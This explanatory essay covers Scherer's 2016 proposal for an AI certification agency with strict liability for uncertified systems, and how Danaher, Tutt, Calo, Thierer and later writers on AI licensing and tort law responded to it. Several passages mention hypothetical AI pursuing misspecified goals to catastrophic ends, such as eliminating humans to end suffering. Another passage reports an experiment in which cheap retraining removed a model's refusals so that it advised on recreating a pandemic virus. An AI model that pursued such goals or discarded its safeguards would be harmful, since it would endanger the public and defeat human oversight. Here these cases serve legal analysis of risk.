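# Matthew Scherer's 2016 Article on Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Its Reception and Influence

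## What did Scherer's article argue and propose?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Matthew U. Scherer, is a law review article about how governments might manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published it in spring 2016, when Scherer was a practising lawyer in Portland, Oregon. He compared how well legislatures, government agencies and courts could manage those risks, and outlined a statute that would divide the work among them. Under this statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA), a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. A company could still sell an uncertified system, but it would face much heavier liability if the system caused harm. Scherer's AIDA is unrelated to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which has the same initials.

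Scherer posted a draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* on SSRN, an online archive where legal scholars share their papers, about a year before the journal printed it. The draft is dated 30 May 2015 and went up the next day. He kept working on it until at least February 2016, the date of a blog post cited in the printed version. Conn (2016), in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, reported that public warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak had led Scherer to the subject. Musk had said in 2014 that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI, which was unusual for a technology executive.

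Scherer found little legal writing to build on. He wrote that scholars had met the prospect of AI regulation with "radio silence", though he allowed that the neighbouring field of law and robotics was further along. His specific claim to novelty was that he had found no earlier work that approached AI regulation as a matter of institutional competence, that is, by asking which public body is best equipped for which task.

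### Why AI is hard to regulate

Ex ante regulation, such as licensing, acts before harm occurs, while ex post regulation acts afterwards, chiefly through lawsuits. Scherer thought AI would be hard to regulate either way. He treated AI as a "public risk", the legal writer Peter Huber's term for mass-produced or widely distributed dangers that the people exposed to them can neither understand nor control.

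A regulator also has to know what it is regulating, and Scherer could find no usable definition of AI. The definitions then in favour described machines that pursue goals, but he thought "goal" was just as hard to define. If a goal is any end that someone can state precisely, even a stamping machine has one. Defining AI by rational action would include harmless chess programs and exclude irrational systems that are dangerous because nobody can predict them. He settled for a definition he admitted was circular, under which AI means machines able to do tasks that would require intelligence in a human. This problem is probably the least serious on his list. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, pointed out that governments already regulate energy, medicine and transport, which are all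 vague terms. Scherer conceded that the law copes with imprecise words all the time.

Unforeseeable behaviour is a harder problem. Scherer's main example is C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology. Pathologists had suspected that the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, might help them predict how a cancer would develop. In a large study of breast cancer, C-Path's analysis showed that features of the stroma were a better guide than features of the cancer cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical thought. This unexpected result harmed nobody, but when a system does cause harm, courts hesitate to hold people responsible for what they could not have foreseen. A learning system's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after it leaves its designers. A court might treat that later experience as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the designer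 from liability, which could leave the victim with nobody to sue. Yet designers build such systems to find solutions that people miss, so they intend the unpredictability in general even if they did not intend the particular act.

Danaher doubted that this gap was very serious, because the law already has forms of liability that do not depend on foresight. AIDA would apply one of them, but only to systems without a certificate.

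Scherer distinguished a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from a loss of general control, in which no human can. A corrupted file, a security breach, the speed of a computer or a flaw in the objectives that programmers chose could cause either. To illustrate flawed objectives, he borrowed a textbook example of a machine that is told to minimise human suffering and concludes that it should eliminate humans. He thought the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms shook financial markets within minutes, was enough to show that people can lose the chance to intervene, even if readers did not accept such extreme scenarios. If the catastrophic scenarios did prove realistic, he argued, lawsuits after the event would be useless and only rules set in advance could help.

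Ex ante rules run into trouble of their own, because of how people do AI research. Scherer described that research with four words, two of them homophones:

- *Discreet* research needs little visible infrastructure. Inspectors can find a nuclear plant, but anyone with a computer and an internet connection can write AI code in a dorm room.
- *Diffuse* research involves people who work on the same component from widely separated places, often with no organisation in common. On one day in April 2015, nine users in at least four countries made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code.
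- *Discrete* research produces separate components at different times and places, without conscious coordination. The author of a component may have no idea that it will end up in an AI system.
- *Opaque* research yields systems whose inner workings outsiders cannot readily inspect or reverse-engineer. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together.

These features also hamper lawsuits, since a victim may face many possible defendants in several countries, each of whom contributed only slightly and indirectly to the harm. A firm that dislikes one country's rules can also move its programmers to another more easily than it could move a factory.

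Scherer then took back much of this. People can develop AI in garages, he wrote, but they will not necessarily lead the field from there. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in two years, and its large rivals had their own projects. If computing power turned out to be crucial, only governments and large corporations might be able to build strong AI for many years, and regulators could easily find them. In 2018, Scherer presented *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference and said that the paper had given concentration less space than scattered development, partly because the largest technology companies had grown so much since. He still thought concentration was the easier problem, because governments invented regulatory agencies to deal with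 powerful companies and could scale those agencies up.

### Legislatures, agencies and courts

In the middle of the article, Scherer considered what each branch of government does well. He gave legislatures the questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear, or whether there are police and military decisions that humans should never hand to machines, because elected members have the best claim to answer them. But legislators lack expertise. They get their technical knowledge from lobbyists and from hearings that only a committee attends, so he argued that they should set the goals and delegate the details.

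Agencies can hire specialists who work on one subject all year, and a legislature can design a new agency to suit the subject. Unlike courts, agencies can also investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone is hurt. But Scherer noted that their chief advantage, expertise, is smaller when a technology is new. Few people understand it, and industry pays them more than agencies do. Experts on the current generation of AI may also misjudge the next. Rulemaking is so slow that a product can be obsolete before the agency issues the rule.

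Courts are good at establishing what happened in one case and dividing responsibility among several parties, but they are bad at judging a technology as a whole because they see it only after it has hurt someone. The evidence at a trial concerns the features that led to the harm, so a jury may never weigh the technology's wider risks. Lawyers with enough money can also find an expert to testify to almost anything. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick the cases that are likely to pay. They would pass over an investor whose program made one ruinous trade but left the portfolio better off overall, even if such people far outnumbered those whom AI had left worse off.

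Scherer ranks institutions only against one another, which leaves a weakness in his proposal. AIDA would have an agency judge whether AI is safe, but he acknowledges that agencies would struggle to recruit people able to do this. He argues that specialists would still be harder to fool than a lay jury or a generalist judge.

### How AIDA would work

Scherer's proposed statute would begin by stating that its purpose is to ensure that AI is safe, secure, under human control and aligned with human interests. It would create an independent agency with a policymaking side and a certification side. The executive would appoint a Board of Governors, subject to the legislature's approval, and the board would make rules after public comment.

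The agency's first large task would be to define AI. It would write and periodically revise the definition, but the legislature would have to ratify each version, because the definition would determine the scope of the agency's power.

Developers need to test a system before they can show that it is safe, so Scherer proposed exempting tests that followed the agency's rules from the strict liability that would otherwise apply to uncertified AI. The tests would have to take place in a closed environment. He suggested that the rules might exclude networked computers, robots that can handle physical objects, or systems above a certain level of computing power.

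A developer could then apply for certification. The application would include the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment used in testing, the test results, and any other information relevant to safety. Agency staff would run their own tests and judge the system against published standards, which might cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals, and ways to keep it under human control. They could limit a certificate to particular settings or safety procedures. New versions and uses of a certified system would go through a faster review.

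Certification would affect tort liability, the duty to compensate someone for wrongful harm. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), that ordinarily means showing that the defendant owed the victim a duty, breached it (by acting carelessly, for instance) and thereby caused a recognised injury, usually of a kind the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Liability for an uncertified system would be strict, so the victim could win without showing that anyone had been careless. It would also be joint and several. Under the traditional rule, as a law school text on Open Casebook explains, the victim may collect the whole sum from any liable party, and a party that pays more than its share may sue the others for "contribution". Under AIDA, every company in the chain, from developer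 to operator, could therefore face a claim for the whole sum.

The agency would use its fees or public money to finance a compensation fund, which would pay claims involving certified systems when the companies involved could not. After every successful negligence suit over the design of a certified system, the agency would publish a report like those American investigators write after air accidents. Programs already in commercial use twelve months before the law's enactment would be presumed exempt, though the agency could set up a separate review for existing systems that seemed dangerous.

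The parties to a lawsuit will often disagree about whether the system that did the damage was still the version the agency certified. A judge would settle this at a pretrial hearing and, if someone had altered the system, would identify the point at which it departed from the certified version. That point would determine which defendants kept the certificate's protection and which faced strict liability. The agency could also make a developer's protection depend on licence terms that forbid sellers from modifying the product.

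### A worked example

As an illustration, with figures that are not Scherer's, suppose an AI system that runs a warehouse starts a fire that does $10 million of damage to the factory next door. One company developed the system, another distributed it, and the warehouse company operates it. All three share responsibility, and a court assigns 70 per cent of it to the developer, 10 per cent to the distributor and 20 per cent to the operator.

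If the system is certified, the factory's owner has to prove negligence against each company it wants money from. If it succeeds against all three, their shares are $7 million, $1 million and $2 million, and the owner recovers in full as long as all three are solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, the outcome depends on where the fire took place. AIDA prescribes joint and several liability only for uncertified systems and otherwise leaves the division of responsibility to ordinary tort law, which in the United States is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's *Apportionment of Liability*, the reference work that Scherer cites on this point, sets out five schemes. Under a scheme in which each defendant owes only its own share, the owner collects $3 million. The fund would not cover the remaining $7 million, because it pays only if all the private entities involved in developing or operating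 the system are insolvent.

If the system is uncertified, the owner has to prove that it caused the damage, and can then collect all $10 million from whichever company has the money. If the operator pays, it can claim $7 million from the developer and $1 million from the distributor. If the developer is bankrupt, the operator recovers $1 million and bears the other $9 million, unless the court makes the distributor cover part of the developer's share.

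| Situation | Owner recovers, certified system | Owner recovers, uncertified system |
|---|---|---|
| No company was careless | Nothing | $10 million |
| All three careless and solvent | $10 million | $10 million |
| All three careless, developer insolvent | $3 million to $10 million, depending on the state's rule | $10 million |
| All three careless and insolvent | Up to $10 million, from the fund | Nothing |

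If the distributor altered a certified system before selling it, the developer would still be liable only for negligence, while the distributor and the operator would face strict liability.

The terms in the top row of the table are the hardest on victims. The fund pays when defendants are bankrupt, but not when nobody was careless. The C-Path example warns about this second kind of harm, since a learning system can do damage that a careful designer could not have foreseen. Certification would therefore shift the losses from unforeseeable accidents from companies to the people injured, and whether that is fair depends on how many such accidents the agency's testing would prevent. Oddly, the bottom row gives victims of uncertified systems, which are presumably riskier, no fund to turn to if the companies fail.

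### The alternatives

Scherer called AIDA a middle course and said it was easy to think of alternatives "at least as plausible". A lighter one would have the government subsidise research into AI safety, perhaps with tort rules that penalise developers who ignore the results. He had argued earlier that subsidies alone would achieve little, because private spending would far exceed them. A heavier one would follow American drug regulation and require an agency to approve each system before it could be sold. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency on that model, and Scherer accepted that such rigour might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk. His intermediate options were compulsory insurance, which would leave insurers to price the risk, and "sunshine laws" that would require companies to publish their code and specifications so that the public could look for hazards. He also suggested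 a minimum wage for AI systems, set high enough to cover the harm they could be expected to cause.

In the article, Scherer describes AIDA, his choice among these options, as a way to start a conversation. At the Atlanta conference two years later, he said that he was still offering it "more to start a conversation than because I am confident" that it was the right approach. He spent the last part of that talk on the disclosure idea instead, which was inspired by the European Union's chemicals rules, and used Wikipedia to illustrate how the public might report risks.

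## Who cited the article, and how did it come to be grouped with Calo and Tutt?

People began responding to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* before the journal printed it. The first responses dealt mainly with Scherer's account of why AI is hard to regulate. By 2017, opponents of AI regulation were grouping AIDA with proposals by two other American lawyers, Andrew Tutt and Ryan Calo, although the three proposals have less in common than the grouping suggests.

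### Early readers

Working from the draft, Danaher broke Scherer's account into eight separate problems: one of definition, one of foreseeability, two of control, and four that come from the way people do AI research. He expected diffuse and opaque research to cause the most trouble. When developers work in many countries, governments have to coordinate, and he had little confidence in them given their record on climate change and nuclear proliferation. He also thought opacity would get worse as regulators came to rely on AI themselves. He was less worried than Scherer about definition, and would have the legislature write a vague, over-inclusive one and let regulators work out which systems deserved their attention.

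Danaher discussed the remedy in a second commentary for the same institute in November 2015. He called AIDA clever and thought it would probably be better than nothing, but he raised two objections based on points Scherer himself had made. First, the agency may have nobody to regulate. The threat of joint and several liability gives everyone in a supply chain a reason to want a certificate only if they intend to produce something like a consumer product, and a loose network of programmers may not. Second, if a learning system can behave in ways its designers never anticipated, the agency's staff are in no position to certify it as safe.

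Scherer has a partial answer to the first objection, since he expected large companies to lead the field. The second is harder to answer, because a mistaken certificate makes the victim's lawsuit harder to win. Danaher concluded that anyone who considered AI an existential threat would probably see little value in this kind of regulation.

Conn's January 2016 article introduced the draft to readers of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It mostly quotes Scherer on how to define AI and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Conn highly recommends the draft but does not mention AIDA or certification.

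In his 2018 talk at the Atlanta Fed, Scherer addressed the worry about opaque systems. He said people have managed technologies they did not understand for centuries, and his favourite example was medicine. Doctors had a smallpox vaccine in the late 1700s, before anyone knew what a virus was. Governments now deal with this lack of understanding by requiring companies to test a drug rigorously before they sell it, a system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs in the United States. Scherer said he was "absolutely not" suggesting the same for AI. He wanted only to show that a regulator can manage a risk without knowing how the technology works. This partly answers Danaher's second objection, though a drug, unlike a learning system, does not change after the agency has tested it.

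Scherer also criticized the informal alternatives. Consumers usually take their money elsewhere only after a product has hurt someone. Insurers struggle to estimate the risks of a new technology, which weakens the case for the compulsory insurance he had listed as an option in 2016. Companies that dislike an industry standard can leave the body that sets it, so the standards tend to be either weak or unenforced.

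Greg Scopino, a lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, gave the response in a personal capacity. He had not come across the idea of "public risk" before and thought it suited the flash crashes that had become more common since 2010. He had also reached similar conclusions about tort law. Many trading offences require proof that a person intended them, which is hard to provide when a program made the trade. In "wash trading", for instance, a trader buys from and sells to himself, and an algorithm may do this without anyone intending it.

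Scopino's doubts were practical. He thought regulators could often do without a definition of AI if they looked at what a system did. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), for example, a man sold software that told customers when to buy and sell futures, and he legally counted as a commodity trading adviser whatever the software was. Certification looked much harder. The CFTC had angered the industry by proposing a repository for the source code of trading algorithms. Firms feared that hackers would break in, or that an economist who read their code would soon go to work for a competitor. They also doubted that the agency could understand the code. AIDA would ask developers for their source code too, so it would probably meet the same resistance.

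### Tutt's agency for algorithms

A year before Scherer's talk, Tutt had drawn the opposite lesson from medicine in *An FDA for Algorithms*. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in his own name, proposed that companies should need a federal agency's approval before selling certain algorithms. He was concerned about algorithms that learn. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a question in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only guess why. Tutt expected such failures to become common. He distinguished an algorithm's predictability (how easily its outputs can be foreseen) from its explainability (how easily they can be explained afterwards).

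He gave three reasons for not leaving the matter to lawsuits:

- Courts have a workable idea of what it means for a person to be negligent, but none of what it means for an algorithm. A self-driving car might cause one collision deliberately to avoid a worse one.
- It is hard to trace a harm to its source. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the cause might be a programmer's error, skewed training data, discrimination in society at large, or chance.
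- It is hard to say which people are responsible. One company may sell the code, another the training data, and a third a service in which a human confirms each decision.

Scherer had described much the same difficulties. Under AIDA's liability rules for uncertified systems, courts would not have to decide whether an algorithm's behavior was negligent, and victims would not have to wait while companies divided the blame, but tracing the harm would remain a problem. Tutt also argued that courts respond too slowly to rare but severe harms, an objection no liability rule can meet. He conceded that tort law had coped with cars, if imperfectly.

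His agency would begin by sorting algorithms, so that most of them could escape federal scrutiny altogether. He offered a possible scale:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully determined, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equated with human intelligence |
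| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively |

The first three types on the scale differ in how well people can predict them, while the last two differ in what they can do. A program that passes a Turing test (by convincing a human judge that it is human) may therefore also be a black box. An agency would need to assess predictability and ability separately before it could use the scale to decide who needs approval.

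Tutt's sample performance standards are more concrete. The maker of a hiring algorithm would have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it did not under-represent any protected group by more than 20 per cent, a figure he took from federal guidelines on employment. The maker of a trading algorithm would have to predict how much its returns would vary and report this to investors. The maker of a self-driving car would have to show, with the same confidence, that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents (the American rate in 2012) and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles.

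The standard for cars shows how demanding approval before sale can be. If fatal accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, even a car that had never had one would need about 265 million miles of driving to meet it. At exactly 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving that far without a fatal accident is e^(−1.13 × 2.65), or about 5 per cent. Tutt left the design of the necessary studies to the agency and the applicant. He also suggested conditional approval, such as for motorway driving only, with penalties for selling an unapproved algorithm or using an approved one outside its conditions.

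Approval was the most aggressive of the powers he described. The agency might also require companies to disclose how their algorithms worked, or develop standards for dividing liability among programmers, distributors and users. He wanted one central agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and two regulators could treat it in two different ways. (Scopino thought an independent AI regulator might not be the best one for finance, where the existing agencies were already becoming AI regulators.)

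Tutt used the history of the FDA to answer people who thought an agency for algorithms was premature. In 1937 a Tennessee company mixed an antibacterial drug with a sweet-tasting liquid used as antifreeze, without testing whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale. But doctors could still give patients any new drug as long as they called it an experiment. While the FDA was delaying approval of thalidomide in the early 1960s, the American manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses this way. The drug caused severe birth defects, and Congress tightened the rules again. Tutt concluded that governments should set up the agency for algorithms before a disaster happens. The thalidomide case also supports AIDA's requirement for closed test environments.

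Tutt thought companies might welcome a federal agency, since its approval could protect them from state rules and lawsuits. Like Scherer, he offered companies relief from litigation in return for submitting their products to review. Under Tutt's plan, however, a company that refused could not sell its product.

### Calo's commission and his primer

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote two works relevant to the comparison. In the first, a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, he called for a Federal Robotics Commission. He complained that agencies, states and courts were dealing with drones, driverless cars and similar machines separately and learning little from one another.

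The second, published three years later, is Calo's (2017) survey *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, which aims to map the questions that AI raises without answering them. Calo sorted them under five headings: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and jobs. He added four more that cut across these, including how governments should organise themselves and what they should buy.

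Calo's discussion of certification shows how much an agency like Scherer's would have to settle. Politicians often suggest that driverless cars should be safer than humans, and Calo asked which humans they meant. A person driving unaided is a lower standard than one with the latest safety features, and a driverless car may be safer on average but more dangerous in some conditions. The government, an independent body or the manufacturer would also have to choose a testing method and carry out the tests. Calo also considered certification in the sense of professional qualifications. Surgeons and lawyers need these, and it is unclear what should replace them when a machine does the work.

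Calo doubted that it was "wise or even feasible" to pass general laws about AI this early. He preferred to build up expertise inside government, study the effects of AI and make smaller changes to existing law. He noted that this piecemeal approach leaves room for experiment and for differences between fields. He also disputed the common belief that law inevitably lags behind technology. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has kept up because it enforces a ban on "unfair and deceptive" practices that applies to any technology. His robotics commission reappears in the survey as one of several ways to supply expertise, along with a federal advisory committee and more technical staff in every branch of government.

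Calo was even more sceptical about existential risk. He wrote that AI posed no such threat in the foreseeable future, and that too much talk of one would distract policymakers from present harms. He argued that nothing in the research of 2017 pointed towards general intelligence, though the field has changed greatly since then. He also questioned the logic of a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips destroys the Earth for raw materials. He found it unlikely that a system could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and yet advanced enough to outwit humanity.

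Scherer replied indirectly in his Atlanta Fed talk, when he returned to the machine that ends suffering by killing everyone. He said such a machine might well understand that its makers meant something else, but would not necessarily care, because it would be focused on the goal they had programmed. If so, great ability does not guarantee a sensible goal. Calo did allow that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some attention, so they disagree partly about how much it deserves.

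### How the three came together

| | Scherer's AIDA | Tutt's agency | Calo's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | AI, as defined by an agency and ratified by the legislature | Certain complex and dangerous algorithms | No single category; each field has its own questions |
| By whom | An agency certifies; courts decide claims | One central federal agency | Mostly existing bodies, with more expertise |
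| Sanction | Strict, joint and several liability for uncertified systems | No sale without approval | None proposed |
| Catastrophic risk | Could justify tougher rules than AIDA | Self-improving AI is probably far off; cars, surgery and power grids matter sooner | Not foreseeable, and a distraction |

Tutt and Calo cited each other, but neither cited Scherer in these works, where only a resemblance connects either of them to him. Tutt acknowledged a debt to Calo's 2014 paper and, in a note on liability, cited Calo and three other legal scholars. Calo cited Tutt as an example of those who find the piecemeal approach inadequate. When Calo observed that AI might cause trouble for civil liability, which is Scherer's subject, he cited an earlier article of his own.

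One early grouping of Scherer, Calo and Tutt came from two opponents of all three, Thierer and Castillo (2016) of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Their July 2016 submission to the White House, *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, argued for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. They promised a longer study, which appeared in August 2017.

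*Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) listed Scherer's AIDA, the robotics commission Calo advocated in 2014, and Tutt's agency together as examples of "concrete regulatory blueprints". Calo's survey, in which he expressed doubts about general AI laws, had not yet come out and would have fitted the list badly.

Thierer and colleagues then wrote that the proposed laws and agencies would require innovators to submit their technologies to regulatory review, and they supported this with a phrase from Scherer's article. The description fits Tutt's plan but not AIDA, which lets a company sell its product without review. They added that such agencies might only advise other officials, which is closer to Calo's commission.

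The mistake matters because their main complaint was that innovators would have to ask permission. They could have drawn a better argument against AIDA from one of their own footnotes, which says that overly strict liability can also discourage innovation. If the liability for uncertified systems were heavy enough, few companies could afford to go without a certificate, and the voluntary scheme would be nearly compulsory. A count of Scherer's citations would include their paper, although it rejects and misdescribes his proposal.

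Danaher had made the opposite mistake, making AIDA sound weaker than it is rather than stricter. He wrote in his second commentary that the agency would not create detailed rules and standards, but in the printed article the agency makes rules and judges each system against published standards.

Kaminski later cited the introduction of Scherer's article, not the pages on AIDA, in *The Developing Law of AI*. Kaminski criticises regulators who treat AI as a set of risks to reduce, because they try to improve the technology without asking whether anyone should use it at all. The criticism applies to certification, which tests whether a system is safe but not whether it is wanted, although Scherer did leave some questions of that kind to the legislature.

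These readers used different parts of the article:

| Part of the article | Who took it up |
|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Danaher, who thought it might be too narrow; Scopino, who thought regulators could often manage without one |
| List of problems | Danaher's first commentary; Conn |
| Comparison of institutions | Danaher's second commentary |
| AIDA | Danaher's second commentary; Scopino; Thierer and colleagues |
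| Introduction only | Kaminski |

These few readers are not a random sample, and most of them wrote within three years of the draft. Danaher, Conn and Scopino were writing about the article itself, so they naturally covered much of it. These responses cannot show which part later scholars cite most.

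## How has the proposal fared in debates over an AI agency and liability?

AIDA combines an agency with a liability rule, and later writers have tended to focus on one or the other. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, cite Scherer for the agency. They list his proposal as the first of several that go beyond ethics codes, describe it as a state regulator that would certify AI after safety tests, and treat Tutt's proposal as a variation on it. They don't mention how certification would affect liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites Scherer for the liability rule, in a footnote on scholars who would largely replace negligence with other rules. Ramakrishnan mentions strict liability for uncertified AI there, but not that negligence would still govern certified AI.

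Scherer's proposal has been mostly absent from the debate over an "FDA for AI." The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, dates proposals for an AI agency from 2017, a year after his article, and lists Tutt's first. Thierer attacked AIDA in 2017, but he and Neil Chilson do not mention it in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). These works are still relevant to AIDA because an agency that certifies AI shares many of the problems of one that licenses it.

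### The case for a single regulator

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence, models would have to pass safety tests before release, and outside experts would audit them. In 2024 the AI Now Institute saw an advantage in making companies vet their systems before the public used them, but it did not commit to the idea of such a regime. It feared "check-box certification", capture of the agency by the industry, and a distraction from laws that existing agencies could already enforce.

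Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, attributes the success of the agency's method to two powers that depend on each other in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The FDA can make a company run experiments, and it can veto the product if the results are poor. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a successful company has to stay on good terms with the regulator. AIDA keeps the experiments but does not let the agency veto a product.

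### Do the objections apply to AIDA?

According to Carpenter, drug approval assumes that the regulator can say what the product is, who is responsible for it and which harms to look for, and that it can observe the trials as they take place. Frontier AI fits these assumptions poorly. Low-rank adaptation, a way of retraining a model with little computation, can turn one system into many, and the regulator has to decide which of them count as new products. A broad definition would give it too much to review, and a narrow one would let dangerous models through. No one has a list of what could go wrong with AI, and medicine took a century or more to be able to list most of the harms a drug might do. For AI, Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and machines invent detailed accounts of possible disasters, much as armies play war games.

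AIDA's agency would have the same trouble writing its safety standards. It could limit a certificate to particular settings, but that suits a driving system better than a model that both writes software and answers medical questions. AIDA does have an advantage with adapted models. A licensing agency has to find unapproved products before they do harm. Under AIDA, an altered system loses its protection even if the agency doesn't know it exists, and a court can work out who altered it once somebody sues.

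The R Street Institute points out that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. Delay would be partly a different problem under AIDA, because a company could sell its product while it waited for review. Updates are harder to handle, because a new version falls outside the old certificate until the agency has reviewed it. A developer that immediately repaired a dangerous flaw in a certified system would face strict liability for the repaired version until the review ended. If it waited, it would keep the certificate and risk only a negligence suit, although a plaintiff who learned of the delay would have a strong case. Scherer proposed a faster review for new versions but no exemption for urgent repairs. His agency would need to create such an exemption, and presumably could.

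R Street Institute authors argue that an agency devoted to one industry runs the highest risk of capture, since the agency and the industry both dislike disruption and established companies can use the rules to raise their rivals' costs. Scherer had set this worry aside in 2016, writing that money buys influence with legislatures, agencies and courts alike, and he declined to say which of them suffers most. A captured agency could not use AIDA to keep a newcomer off the market, but it could refuse the newcomer a certificate, and every distributor and customer would then risk a claim for the whole of any damage. Scherer expected joint and several liability to make some companies bring their development work in-house, and strict liability to drive others out of an industry. Both effects would favour large firms.

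The same R Street Institute piece questions whether one agency could have the right expertise. One agency can hold technical knowledge of AI, but the knowledge needed to judge its use in policing or transport is already spread across dozens of agencies. A single regulator for every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator". The objection about expertise applies fully to AIDA, because Scherer imagined the agency certifying a system for road vehicles and then, after a quicker review, for aircraft, which assumes that its staff understand both.

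Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, share Scherer's doubts about how much legislators and regulators know, but they would have governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators. These regulators might find it easier than a government agency to pay for specialists. But their customers would be the companies they oversee, which raises the problem of capture again.

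The Supreme Court has also reduced judicial deference to agencies since Scherer wrote. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. This change would affect AIDA less than many regulatory schemes, because the legislature would ratify the agency's definition of AI, and whether a system meets a published standard is largely a question of fact. But generalist judges, the officials Scherer trusted least with technology, would decide any dispute over the extent of the agency's other powers.

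### Regulating the technology or its uses

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting at the research stage, as well as what people do with it. Their list of the best earlier work on regulating AI in advance includes Tutt but not Scherer. They open with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology involving a language model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. After researchers spent about $200 on retraining it, the model gave advice on recreating a deadly pandemic virus. Rules for AI in hospitals or cars would not cover such a case. Models also develop abilities that nobody intended to give them. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT on language, but it turned out to play chess well.

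Black and Murray lean towards regulation by use. They think the authorities that already oversee medicines, for instance, should quickly set norms for AI in their own fields. They do want these rules to fit into one coherent regime, because they expect separate regulators to leave gaps and contradict one another. They also set out how governments have usually matched rules to risks:

| Kind of risk | Usual response | Example |
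|---|---|---|
| Falls on individuals; money can compensate | Lawsuits after the event | Defective products |
| Falls on individuals; calls for more caution | Authorisation of the provider | Financial services |
| Falls on individuals; money cannot compensate | Licensing and continued monitoring | Medicines |
| Affects a whole system; money can compensate | Rules in advance, and remedies afterwards | Payment systems |
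| Affects a whole system; money cannot compensate | Tight control of development as well as use | Nuclear power |

AIDA is closest to the fourth row because it combines testing in advance with lawsuits afterwards. It does not fit the fifth, because a company that skips certification faces only higher damages, and money cannot remedy the harms in that row. Scherer recognized this and allowed that a catastrophic risk might justify requiring approval before sale.

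AIDA would create a dedicated AI agency, in line with Arbel and colleagues' view that AI should be regulated as a technology rather than use by use. But it would do little to regulate research beyond its rule on closed test environments.

### Negligence and its gaps

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and used for many different tasks. He favors it partly because product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, while negligence can also cover a model that a company uses only internally, gives away, or loses to thieves through poor security. He also worries that strict liability may lead developers to withhold powerful functions that would have been worth having, because they would have to pay for the harm their models do to outsiders but would not be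 paid for the good the models do them.

Scherer is closer to this position than the footnote suggests, because AIDA would apply negligence to every certified system. AIDA would therefore have the gaps that Ramakrishnan finds in negligence law. For example, negligence law seldom compensates purely financial or emotional injury, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would have courts draw on criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs to require developers to take care not to release systems that do things that would be illegal for a person to do.

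Another gap is that the victim has to prove carelessness, which can take a long and expensive search through the developer's records. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. This reform would do more for victims of certified systems than anything in Scherer's outline.

Ramakrishnan's more general complaint is that liability discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. Society depends on these companies to discover what their models can do, but a company that records a danger may be creating evidence for a plaintiff. AIDA addresses part of this problem by requiring applicants to disclose what they know about safety. After certification, Scherer's outline requires nothing more unless the product changes, and whatever the developer then learns about the system can help someone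 prove negligence.

Drug regulators try to fill the same gap by requiring studies after approval, but the results are not encouraging. Carpenter cites research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further study.

Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone cannot govern frontier AI. He calls for government bodies or neutral outside experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks. This is much like Scherer's combination of an agency and the courts, though Ramakrishnan does not present the idea as coming from Scherer.

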